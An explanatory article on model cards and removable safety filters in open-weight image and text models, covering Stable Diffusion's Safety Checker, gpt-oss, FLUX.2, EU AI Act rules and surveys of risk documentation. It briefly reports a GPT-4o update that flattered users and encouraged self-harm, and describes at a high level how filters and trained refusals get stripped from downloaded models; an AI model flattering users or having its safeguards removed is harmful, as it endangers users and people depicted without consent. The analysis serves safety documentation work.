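# Model cards and configurable safety filters in the release of open generative models

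## What an open release contains and who controls each part

A generative model produces text, images or other media from a written instruction, the prompt. The company or research group that trains one can keep it on its own machines and offer access over the internet, or publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that the model uses to turn an input into an output. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is an open-weight model. "Open source" is usually the wrong name for it because, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves, and some attach restrictive licences. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight text models, and Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is an open-weight image generator.

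Developers often publish two safeguards along with the weights. A model card is a document that describes the model, its purpose, its limits and risks, and how the developer tested it. An inference-time filter is separate software that checks prompts or outputs while the model runs and blocks those that seem to break a policy. The developer controls neither once the files are on someone else's computer.

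### The people and the parts

Any release involves four roles. The developer trains and publishes the model, a model hub such as Hugging Face or Civitai hosts it for download, a deployer runs it for itself or for others, and the user types the prompt. One party can hold several roles. Stability AI, the start-up behind the Stable Diffusion release, offered the same model as a download and through its own website, DreamStudio (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). On a website, the deployer decides whether to run a filter that might stop the user. Someone who runs the model on a home computer is both deployer and user, so a filter can stop them only if they choose to run it.

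*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists weights, code, datasets, documentation and licence among the components of an AI system, any of which a developer may publish or withhold. One example is the download page for *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, a version of Stable Diffusion from CompVis, the research group where the work began. Several folders hold the model, including a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers and the network that forms the image. A separate folder, safety_checker, holds the filter, and the README file is the model card. The inference code, which loads and runs these components, comes separately. People can use Diffusers, a library from Hugging Face, or CompVis' own sample script, which calls the filter as an extra step, according to the description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. The model can produce an image without the filter.

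| Part | Who can change a downloaded copy | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with the file, by training them further, merging or compressing them | Publish a new version |
| Inference code | Anyone who can edit a script or run the weights in other software | Publish an update, which users may skip |
| Model card | Anyone who republishes the model can rewrite it or leave it out | Edit the original page |
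| Licence | Nobody alone, though people can add terms to their own altered versions | Try to enforce it |
| Filter | Whoever runs the model can adjust, replace or delete it | Publish a better one |

The licence differs from the other parts of a release because it binds people in law and has no effect on what the software does. Under CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the Stable Diffusion licence, anyone who passes on the model or a derivative (an altered version) must include the same list of forbidden uses, but need not include the model card. The BigCode licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, goes further by requiring people who share a modified model to keep the documentation and describe their changes in documentation that is at least as good.

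### One request by two routes

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes how a commercial image service handles a request, such as one for a sexual picture of a real actress. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it violates them. A monitoring model then checks the text again, along with any picture the user uploaded. Both checks are input filters. The image generator has its own safeguard, because OpenAI used classifiers to keep some explicit material out of its training data. The monitoring model also serves as an output filter by checking the finished picture before the user sees it. For biological misuse, OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards and suspends some accounts. Users cannot remove any of these safeguards.

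OpenAI tested the whole system, including its filters, on prompts it wrote to provoke violations. With the Sunburst version of the model, 1.09% of these prompts led to a violating image being shown. Of the sexual prompts, only 10.4% led to a harmless image, while 89.1% were blocked and 0.52% led to a violating image being shown. Of the hateful prompts, 87.7% led to a harmless image and 11.9% were blocked. Some blocking happens before the model generates an image, so these figures don't show what the weights alone would have produced. They do suggest that for sexual content the service relies heavily on software outside the weights, which a download of the weights alone would not include.

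If a user gives the same request to a local copy of Stable Diffusion, no company receives the prompt. The 2022 package has no input filter, so the prompt goes straight to the generator. The output filter, called the Safety Checker, then compares the finished picture with a stored list of sexual concepts, and the user gets a black square if it finds a match. The user can remove this filter with a small edit to the code. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think external filters are well worth releasing with open-weight models, but they also call them "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model.

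A safeguard trained into a model is harder to remove than a separate filter because it has no files of its own to delete. OpenAI built two such safeguards into gpt-oss, a pair of text models whose weights it released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful material, especially on biological hazards, out of the training data, and later trained the models to refuse a wide range of requests. The refusals are stored in the same weights as the models' other abilities, so undoing them requires fine-tuning, that is, further training on chosen examples, which takes data, computing power and some skill. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning will undo the safeguards of any model, so the practical aim is to make the work difficult. But once one person has done it and shared the result, others can download the altered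 model as easily as the original. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data, so that the model never learns from them, can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. The evidence is uneven in the studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed. Data filtering gave more durable protection when it covered whole fields of science than when it targeted a disposition such as toxicity, and one implementation was ineffective on gpt-oss.

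### False positives and false negatives

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks an acceptable item and a false negative when it lets a violating one through. For example, if a service generates 1,000 pictures and 50 break its policy, its output filter might block 40 of the violating pictures and 20 harmless ones, such as beach scenes and classical nudes. The filter then misses 10 of the 50 violating pictures, a false negative rate of 20%, and blocks 20 of the 950 harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 2%. A third of the blocked pictures are harmless despite the low false positive rate, because the service generates far more harmless pictures than violating ones.

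Many filters score each item and block those above a threshold. Raising the threshold lets through more harmless images, such as beach scenes, but also more violations. Adding a safeguard can involve the same tradeoff, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) shows for an earlier image generator. In tests based on attacks by outside testers, the system stayed within policy 95.5% of the time when it blocked prompts and outputs, and it complied with 94.1% of acceptable requests. With the chat model's own refusals added, it stayed within policy 97.1% of the time but complied with only 85.6% of acceptable requests, so violations fell by about a third while wrongful refusals more than doubled.

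People in different positions will disagree about which error is worse. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a surveillance system. Its operators may care most about false negatives, the people it failed to detect, while those under surveillance may care most about false positives. The paper recommends that developers publish all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritized and why.

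### The 2019 proposal and the 2022 release

That advice was part of the proposal that introduced model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented at a conference in January 2019. They argued that buyers and users had no way to learn about a model's systematic errors beforehand. For example, commercial face recognition's failures on darker-skinned women were discovered only after the systems were in use. They proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany each released model, and wrote two samples, one for a smile detector and one for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The second is the sort of model that can serve as a filter, and in its card they ruled out fully automated moderation as a use. They acknowledged a weakness of the idea, that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

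Stable Diffusion came with a model card, a licence and an optional safety filter. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, and the model ran in under 10 gigabytes of memory on consumer graphics cards. In mid-August 2022 Stability AI gave access only to researchers, just over a thousand of them according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The model leaked before its public release, ActuIA reported, and users of the forum 4chan were soon making nude images with it. The filter's weights appear in the commit history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022) on 20 August, and Stability AI opened the download to everyone on 22 August.

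In CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, Rombach and Esser listed impersonation without consent among the misuses, in a section taken whole from the card of another image generator, DALL-E Mini. They also warned that the training data contained adult material and that the model was therefore unfit for products "without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". According to the commit list on Hugging Face (2022), a description of the filter was added to the version 1.4 card only on 30 August, eight days after the public release. The contributor natolambert wrote in that edit, *Add safety module functionality to readme*, that the model was intended to be used with the Safety Checker and that the list of blocked concepts was secret to hinder reverse engineering. In the discussion under the edit, a reader asked for at least a hint of what the filter detected besides nudity, since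 people might want to be sure that the model would not produce certain things, or to know whether the filter was hiding too much.

### Adjustable filters and permanent copies

In its 22 August announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI says the filter removes outputs that the model's user may not want, and that its parameters "can be readily adjusted". If the filter exists for the user's comfort, it makes sense for the user to set it, which partly explains why Stability AI published a safeguard that anyone can loosen.

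A children's website and a life-drawing class need different filter thresholds, and the developer can't know in advance which of them will download the model. Solaiman and colleagues note that false positives drive users away, and that a hidden filter can distort how well the model appears to perform. Researchers measuring a model's biases need to see its output with the filter off. Other deployers will want the filter on and improved. *Making Stable Diffusion Safer for Third Parties*, a thread for people adding image generation to their websites, praises the default filter for catching the sexual images that ordinary prompts sometimes produce, but complains that the black square shown instead is not much better for the customer. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around the models and make their own decisions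 about keeping those systems safe.

Another reason to make a safety filter adjustable is that a fixed one offers little more protection against a determined person who can edit the code. This argument is weaker for everyone else. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. For those users, the default setting may well determine what they see.

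A developer that makes a mistake in an open release cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it offline or upload it elsewhere. The larger gpt-oss model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone. A hub can delete its own copy, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers but a much smaller one to motivated ones.

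The licence does not give the licensors full control over how a released model is used. CompVis' copyright grant is irrevocable, and although the licensors reserve the right to restrict misuse remotely, they cannot reach a copy on a disconnected computer. BigScience, whose licence served as a template for Stable Diffusion's, regards use restrictions as a deterrent that may not be enough once a model is openly available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites Meta, whose licence prohibited military applications but whose models were allegedly used in them.

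All of the developer's safety work therefore has to happen before release, and its effect afterwards depends on people the developer will mostly never meet. Whether a model card and a removable filter reduce harm may depend on who needs protection. Someone who doesn't want to see a sexual picture probably benefits from the filter and has no motive to switch it off. A company that wants to keep its customers probably benefits too, if its staff read the card and set the filter sensibly. The actress in the example will never see the card, and the person who wants the picture controls the filter that might protect her.

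## Writing the risk sections of a model card

A deployer who wants to configure a safety filter sensibly has to know what the model can produce and what the filter misses, and the model card is the obvious place to look for both. Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections for a card, and most of what they ask about risk falls under "Intended Use", "Ethical Considerations" and "Caveats and Recommendations". Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* puts similar material under "Uses", "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" and "Evaluation", but neither format has a field for a filter.

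Hugging Face recommends dividing the work among three roles. The developer who ran the training supplies test results and technical limits. A "sociotechnic" writes about bias and risk. This is someone who studies how technology and society affect each other, such as a lawyer or a rights advocate. A project organizer describes the intended uses and is the contact person. In a small project, one engineer probably does all of this, and that engineer is least equipped to fill in the bias and risk sections.

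The product and figures in the table below are invented. The product is a small studio's "try-on" model, which takes a photograph of a person and a picture of a coat and produces a picture of the person wearing the coat.

| Field | Empty entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | For creative and commercial projects | Showing adults in coats and jackets, from photographs they supply themselves, on shop websites |
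| Out-of-scope use | Not for unsuitable purposes | Swimwear, which the training data lacked; advice on sizes |
| Foreseeable misuse | Please use responsibly | Undressing the person in a photograph; 31 of 200 attempts succeeded with the filter off, 6 with it on |
| Limitations and bias | May reflect biases in the training data | Distorts the body in 4% of pictures of people standing and 19% of pictures of wheelchair users |
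| Safety evaluation | Extensively tested | Two outside testers made the 200 attempts in May, using text and photographs; the card links to their scoring rules |
| Mitigations | We take safety seriously | No nude photographs in the training data; an output filter, on by default |
| Contact for reports | Open a discussion | An address for people who find fake pictures of themselves, with a reply in two working days; another for errors in the card |

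### Intended use, out-of-scope use and misuse

An intended-use entry should cover only uses that were tested. If the studio tried its model only on coats and jackets, "fashion images" is too broad. Mitchell and colleagues also ask whether the model is for entertainment, hobbyists or businesses, because the answer helps readers judge how well the model will handle unusual inputs. Hugging Face separates direct use from downstream use (fine-tuning the model or building it into an app) and marks the downstream field as optional. That is odd for open-weight models, since downstream use is much of the reason for publishing weights.

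*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), summarizing the 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues, describes out-of-scope uses as those that people might easily confuse with the intended ones. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples limits a model to black-and-white images and refers readers to the same group's classifier for colour images. The evidence for such an entry is a failed test or a known gap in the training data.

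Misuse needs different evidence, and the template is confusing on this point. Under out-of-scope use, Hugging Face asks authors to list foreseeable misuse, which it explains as using the model "in a way it will not work for". That describes a shop that tries the model on swimsuits and gets bad pictures, but not someone who wants to make nude images of a colleague, where the harm comes from the model working. An author can only find out how well the model works for that purpose by trying it or asking someone else to try. A deployer who reads about the swimsuit problem will look for another model, while one who reads about the nude images will check the filter, so it makes sense to write the two entries separately even though the template gives them one box.

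Mitchell and colleagues want model card authors to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If the authors can't tell, they should write that they considered the risk and that it remains unknown. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), which covers drafting the card with a language model, keeps that instruction. A language model can easily produce a plausible list of risks for an image generator, but it has no basis for reporting that 31 of 200 attempts succeeded unless somebody made the attempts.

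Developers may worry that listing a misuse will advertise it, but this seems a weak reason to leave it out of a try-on model's card, because anyone who wants to undress a person in a photograph will think of using the model without being told. The entry needs to state the kind of attack and its success rate, but it can leave out the prompts that worked.

### Limitations and bias

Hugging Face defines a bias as a stereotype or a difference in performance that disadvantages some groups, a risk as a socially relevant problem that the model might cause, and a limitation as a likely way for the model to fail. It acknowledges that these categories sometimes overlap. In practice, one set of test results can establish a limitation, but a claim about bias needs separate results for each group.

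The two sample cards from 2019 show why a risk section should report results by group and by model version. The smile detector had a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, so a larger share of the older men it labelled as smiling were not smiling. An average over everyone would have hidden this. The toxicity classifier's first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated such terms more evenly. A website that used the first version as a filter might well have blocked harmless comments by gay people, and its operators would not have learned of this risk from a card written for version 5.

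"May reflect biases in the training data" is true of nearly every model, so it gives a deployer no reason to do anything differently. Hugging Face pairs the limitations field with one for recommendations, which it says can range from "downsample your image" to filtering explicit content. If an author can't think of a recommendation to go with a limitation, they may not have described the limitation precisely enough.

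### Safety evaluation, mitigations and contact

The template's "Societal Impact Assessment" covers whether the model is safe for children to use and whether anyone has tested it for violence and for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), including sexual images of children. This is the most relevant part of the form for someone deploying an image generator, but Hugging Face makes it optional. Most of its questions can also be answered with just "yes", while a reader needs to know who did the testing, how many attempts they made, what inputs they used, what they counted as a violation and whether a filter was running. If the card doesn't mention the filter, a deployer can't tell whether a low violation rate is due to the weights or to filtering software that the deployer may not install.

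Google's *Explore a model card* puts the test method, findings, remaining risks and mitigations in one part of the card, which makes it harder to list a mitigation without evidence that it worked. Mitchell and colleagues ask for mitigations under ethical considerations, while Hugging Face mentions them only in its description of the bias and risk section. For an open-weight model, the card should also state the stage at which the developer applied each mitigation, so that a deployer can see which ones come with the download.

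The template's contact field is for people with corrections to the card, suggestions or questions. Someone who has found a fake nude picture of herself online has a more urgent message, which shouldn't wait in a queue of bug reports. Developers only need to assign a person who reads the messages and has the authority to act on them.

*Building Trust* (2024) proposes adding a scope statement that lists known problems the developer does not intend to fix or cannot fix, so that people know about them before they report a hazard. Its example is a language model with "no protections", for which prompt injections (instructions hidden in the model's input to hijack it) are out of scope. A deployer who reads such a blunt statement knows to supply the protections. But a developer could also use a scope statement to dismiss every awkward report in advance.

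### What to write about a filter

A filter is usually a model itself, so it needs its own entry or its own card, and the entry should begin with the categories it covers. "NSFW" ("not safe for work") is too vague for a deployer to rely on, because it might or might not include gore, swimwear or nudity in Renaissance art. The toxicity classifier's card is clearer because it defines toxic as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. Listing the categories that the filter ignores is just as important, since a deployer may otherwise assume that a "safety" filter also stops violence.

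The entry should then give the threshold and the error rates measured at it. The smile detector's card gives all its error rates at a threshold of 0.5. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an online card include a slider so that readers can see how the errors change with the threshold. The entry should also describe the test images or comments. The toxicity card, for example, includes the caveat that the classifier's test data are artificial sentences covering only a small set of very specific comments.

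The remaining items are easy to write, as they need no experiment or only one:

- the version, because a result for one version may not hold for the next
- whether the filter is on by default, and in which software
- how to adjust it or turn it off, and what the user sees when it blocks something
- what the model produces without it

Developers have the most reason to leave out the last of these items, since it may be embarrassing. But some deployers will run the weights without the filter, and for them it will be the only description that fits their system.

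Where a model card puts risk information also matters. In a small survey by Hugging Face, readers' priorities included the model's task, its training data and sample code. Some readers thought that risks and limitations should sit beside the out-of-scope uses. A line about the filter next to the sample code may therefore reach people who never scroll down to the risk section.

### The cards of the Safety Checker and FLUX.2 [dev]

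The Safety Checker, Stable Diffusion's output filter, has its own page on Hugging Face. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* contains the phrase "More information needed" more than 25 times. The phrase fills the fields for the description, developer, licence, training data, testing and contact. The card's only description of what the filter does is that it can identify an "NSFW image". The card gives no list of categories, no threshold and no error rate.

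Much of the remaining text is about other models. The bias section opens by citing research on language models, although the Safety Checker classifies images. Several paragraphs below that come from the card of CLIP, the image-recognition model on which CompVis based the filter. They include CLIP's accuracy at guessing people's gender (above 96% for every racial group), race (about 93%) and age (about 63%). None of this measures how often the filter misses a sexual image, or whether it blocks harmless pictures of women more often than those of men. One of the card's few specific instructions is to use the filter with the Diffusers library and not with Transformers, another Hugging Face library, but the card's sample code imports the filter from Transformers.

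CompVis wrote the card with the Hugging Face team and Ezi Ozoani, who is the first author of Hugging Face's guidebook to model cards. So the people involved knew the form well, but they seem to have lacked the facts, which a template can't supply.

The card of FLUX.2 [dev], an image generator that the start-up Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, is far more informative. Its risk section covers the release stage by stage. Before training, the company worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that combats child sexual abuse material (CSAM), to remove known CSAM and other sexual material from the data. After training, it fine-tuned the model several times to suppress abusive outputs from both text prompts and uploaded photographs. Outside testers then tried to elicit CSAM and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) using text alone, one reference image and several reference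 images. In response, the company fine-tuned the model further, then commissioned a final outside test of about 2,800 prompts before deciding to release it.

The download includes input and output filters for sexual content and for material that infringes intellectual property. The licence requires deployers to use filters or manual review. Black Forest Labs also describes a watermark in the sample code, its usage policies and its efforts to have misused copies taken down, and gives a safety address. A deployer can learn from this which kinds of abuse the company considered and at what stage it acted on each.

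The entry on filters is the weakest part. The company doesn't define "NSFW" or give a version, thresholds or error rates for the filters in the download. It reports "high resilience" in the final test without a figure. Several of the measures, including filters from Hive and Microsoft, belong to FLUX.2 [pro], which the company hosts itself, so a reader has to work out which protections come with the download. The card also has no section on bias or ordinary limitations. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026) found no list of data sources and no datasheet describing the training data, so an outsider can't check the data filtering.

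Here is a filter entry that would repair most of the Safety Checker's card:

| Item | Safety Checker |
|---|---|
| What it checks | The finished image. Nothing checks the prompt. |
| Covers | Nudity and sexual content, by comparing the image with a stored list of concepts. CompVis keeps the list secret. |
| Does not cover | Violence, hateful symbols, or whether a real person in the picture consented |
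| Threshold | A separate similarity score for each concept (CompVis to add the values) |
| Error rates | None available from CompVis. Test the filter on your own images before relying on it. |
| Version | The copy in Stable Diffusion v1.4, dated 20 August 2022 |
| Default | On in Diffusers and in CompVis' sample script. Other software may omit it. Diffusers replaces a blocked image with a black square, and the script replaces it with a stock photograph. |
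| To change it | Whoever runs the model can adjust or remove the filter by editing the code. |
| Without it | The model can produce nude and sexual images, sometimes from ordinary prompts. Its training data contained adult material. |
| Reports | An address for missed images and wrongful blocks (CompVis to add) |

Most of these lines required no new research, because CompVis and Stability AI had already published the facts elsewhere. The thresholds are in the filter's published files, so printing them in the card would reveal little to anyone trying to get round the filter. The main gap is the error rates, but even for those, "none available" is more useful than "More information needed", which could mean that somebody has the results and hasn't added them.

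### What European law requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that they must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on as well.

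The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers a way to comply. Its chapter by Oliver and Bommasani (2025) provides a Model Documentation Form. Signatories to this chapter commit to keeping the documentation up to date, providing the relevant information, and ensuring its quality, integrity and security, according to the law firm AKD's summary, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission considers the code's separate chapter on safety and security relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk".

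These rules do not require developers to publish a good model card. Apart from the training summary, the documents go to the AI Office and to business customers, and the public may never see them. Annex XI of the Act requires every provider to document, among other things, the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, licence, training data and energy use. It requires evaluation results and adversarial tests only for models with systemic risk. The developer of an ordinary image generator could therefore apparently fully meet the documentation requirements without measuring how often its filter fails.

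Open-source developers have fewer obligations. AKD notes that the code's documentation measures do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence that meet the conditions of Article 53(2). The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the architecture and usage. These developers still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide from the Hugging Face community, adds that models developed for research can also be exempt.

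Publishing a model's weights is therefore not enough to exempt its developer from the documentation requirements. FLUX.2 [dev] has a non-commercial licence, which the European Open Source AI Index records as not approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the usual definition of open source. Black Forest Labs probably owes the full documentation as a result. The exemption makes some sense if openness already gives people the information they need, as it does for the architecture. It works less well for filters, because nobody can determine a filter's error rate by inspecting the weights. A company that builds on a fully open model may have the least legal claim to the documentation even though it needs it most.

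The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expects providers to have drafted their documentation by now and has opened a channel for reports from companies that build on the models. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, changed other parts of the Act but did not change Article 53.

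That amendment did add a rule that affects filters more directly. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate CSAM or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban covers providers whose systems are meant for this purpose, and also those whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system to make such material.

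The amendment's preamble lists data cleaning, refusal training and filtering among the possible safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when people try foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification. A filter that anyone can remove with a small edit probably doesn't meet this standard on its own. When the preamble covers what a provider must do after people bypass the safeguards, it takes into account how the provider distributes the system, including through open-source releases. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so it may become clearer whether such a filter is enough.

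The legal test under the ban is what a provider could reasonably foresee, and undressing is foreseeable for the try-on studio's model whether or not the studio writes it down. A cautious lawyer might still want to delete the card's entry on misuse, because it admits in writing that the studio foresaw undressing. But the entry also contains the kind of evidence the studio would need to defend its safeguards, since it records that the studio tested its filter and by how much the filter reduced successful attempts. It shows that 6 of the 200 attempts still got through, and the studio would have to argue that this is few enough.

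## What published model cards say about risk

Few real model cards look like the one for the try-on studio. Many have no risk section, and many others have one that contains nothing specific or tested. Even a good risk section matters only if someone reads it and then picks a different model or sets the filter differently. Many studies have counted risk sections, because a program can search thousands of cards for a heading. Far fewer have assessed the quality of the sections, and there is hardly any evidence on what readers do with them.

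### How many cards have a risk section

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 32,111 (43%) of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a model card, and that these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search of the cards found a training section in 74.3%, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. The share of cards with a training section was rising over time, while the share with a limitations section was falling.

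The site has grown enormously since then, but this figure has hardly changed. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found sections on risk, bias, misuse or similar topics in 14% of the 461,181 cards on the site by July 2024. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to extract documentation for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It found technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. The rates were lower for the 1,648 text-to-image models, of which 181 (11%) had stated limitations and 121 (7%) had a safety assessment.

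Surveys of smaller groups give higher figures:

- Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched for safety keywords in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026.
- Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 cards for models of varied types and sizes, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent.
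- Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, ran a keyword check on 18 cards from the most popular tenth of the models they studied.
- Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 documents by hand and answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each. The documents came from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies, and 30 of them made no claim to be model cards.

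| Survey | Cards | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | All 461,181 on Hugging Face, July 2024 | Substantive risk content | 2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A safety-risk assessment that software could extract | 10% |
| Rao and colleagues | All 461,181 on Hugging Face, July 2024 | Any risk section, even a blank one | 14% |
| Liang and colleagues | All 32,111 on Hugging Face, October 2022 | A limitations section | 17% |
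| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents from several sources | Any discussion of bias or ethics | 35% |
| Liang and colleagues | The 100 most downloaded, October 2022 | A limitations section | 39% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 of varied types | A safety evaluation, at least mentioned | About 65% |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular cards | Keywords for intended use, limitations, risk or misuse | 67% |
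| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | At least one safety keyword | 75% |

### Why the percentages differ

Popularity explains part of the spread. Using the same keywords, Liang and colleagues found a limitations section in 17% of all cards, 22% of the top 1,000 and 39% of the top 100. A survey of every card on a model hub mostly covers models that hardly anyone uses, while the top 500 are the ones most deployers will come across.

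The figures depend even more on what a survey counts. Of the 64,116 cards in which Rao and colleagues found a risk section, 52,983 contained only Hugging Face's default text asking the author to fill it in, and some others only referred readers to another card. That left 9,668 cards with real content, or about 2% of all cards on the site, compared with 14% if every risk section counts. The 75% that Chae and colleagues report is probably too high as well, because they counted any card that contained a term from a list of safety words, and such a word can appear without describing any risk of the model.

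Machine extraction can also miss information that model cards contain. The software that Erfan and colleagues used found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. That can't be right, since Hugging Face's template has a section for it and many developers fill it in. The software probably fails to recognize the section. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documents they analysed, including 97 for usage information. A person can easily handle this variation, but a program may not, so the software's figures for limitations and safety assessments may also be too low.

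Reading cards by hand also has problems. Raters in the study by Bhat and colleagues tested their questions on 15 cards, and their agreement was only 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had to clarify three questions before going on. Mamirov and colleagues don't say who graded their 100 cards. The 18 cards that Wu and colleagues checked had a median length of about 1,040 words, more than twice the median for the most-downloaded tenth of models, so they probably aren't typical even of popular cards.

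A deployer can expect most cards for well-known models to contain some text on risk, but the card for a model picked at random from the site most likely contains none.

### What the sections contain

Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the 64,116 risk sections were exact duplicates, partly because many were blank templates. Keeping one copy of each left 2,672 cards. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract the risks from these cards, then removed repeats by hand to produce a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks. Some entries would help a deployer, such as a warning that a model handles certain dialects badly, but others, such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", are true of every model.

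Model cards for popular models contain more text on risk, but much of it is disclaimers. In the 2022 data, 89% of the limitations sections in the top 100 cards included a disclaimer, compared with 12% across the site. A common one was that the model was "not intended for production". Chae and colleagues similarly complained in 2026 that developers warn a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how they tested it, how it failed or what kind of attack made it fail. Such a warning probably protects the developer more than it informs the deployer.

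Model documentation discusses risks more often than it reports test results. In the hand count by Bhat and colleagues, 35% of the documents discussed bias or ethics and 32% listed out-of-scope uses. Fewer than 10% described attempts to reduce an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave measurements to support the discussion. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards in the sample discussed ethics or bias.

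Mamirov and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 2025. More than 90% of the cards they studied covered architecture and performance metrics, but the entries on safety and bias, where they existed, were often superficial. They also had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models, some of them closed. In total, the documentation earned only 84 of 200 possible points for child-safety evaluations, which is worrying for anyone relying on it to judge the risk of CSAM.

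Developers seem more willing to restrict uses than to report tests. For *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) started with 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face and kept the 265 that dealt with ethics. These focused on describing ethical problems and restricting how people may use the model. However, only 21% of the 500 popular cards from 2026 referred to an acceptable-use policy.

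Some model cards do better, and Bhat and colleagues praise the one for PeopleNet, an Nvidia model that detects people, bags and faces in camera images. The card warns of trouble with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and pictures taken in the dark. A shop that wants to count customers can check whether its own cameras would run into these problems.

### Documented risks and recorded incidents

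Because a specific risk section can still cover the wrong risks, Rao and colleagues compared the risks in model cards with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository lists 967 risks that researchers have proposed. In January 2025, the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from media reports, held 869 cases of AI systems causing harm or failing. The team sorted all three collections into the same seven categories, mostly with GPT-4o.

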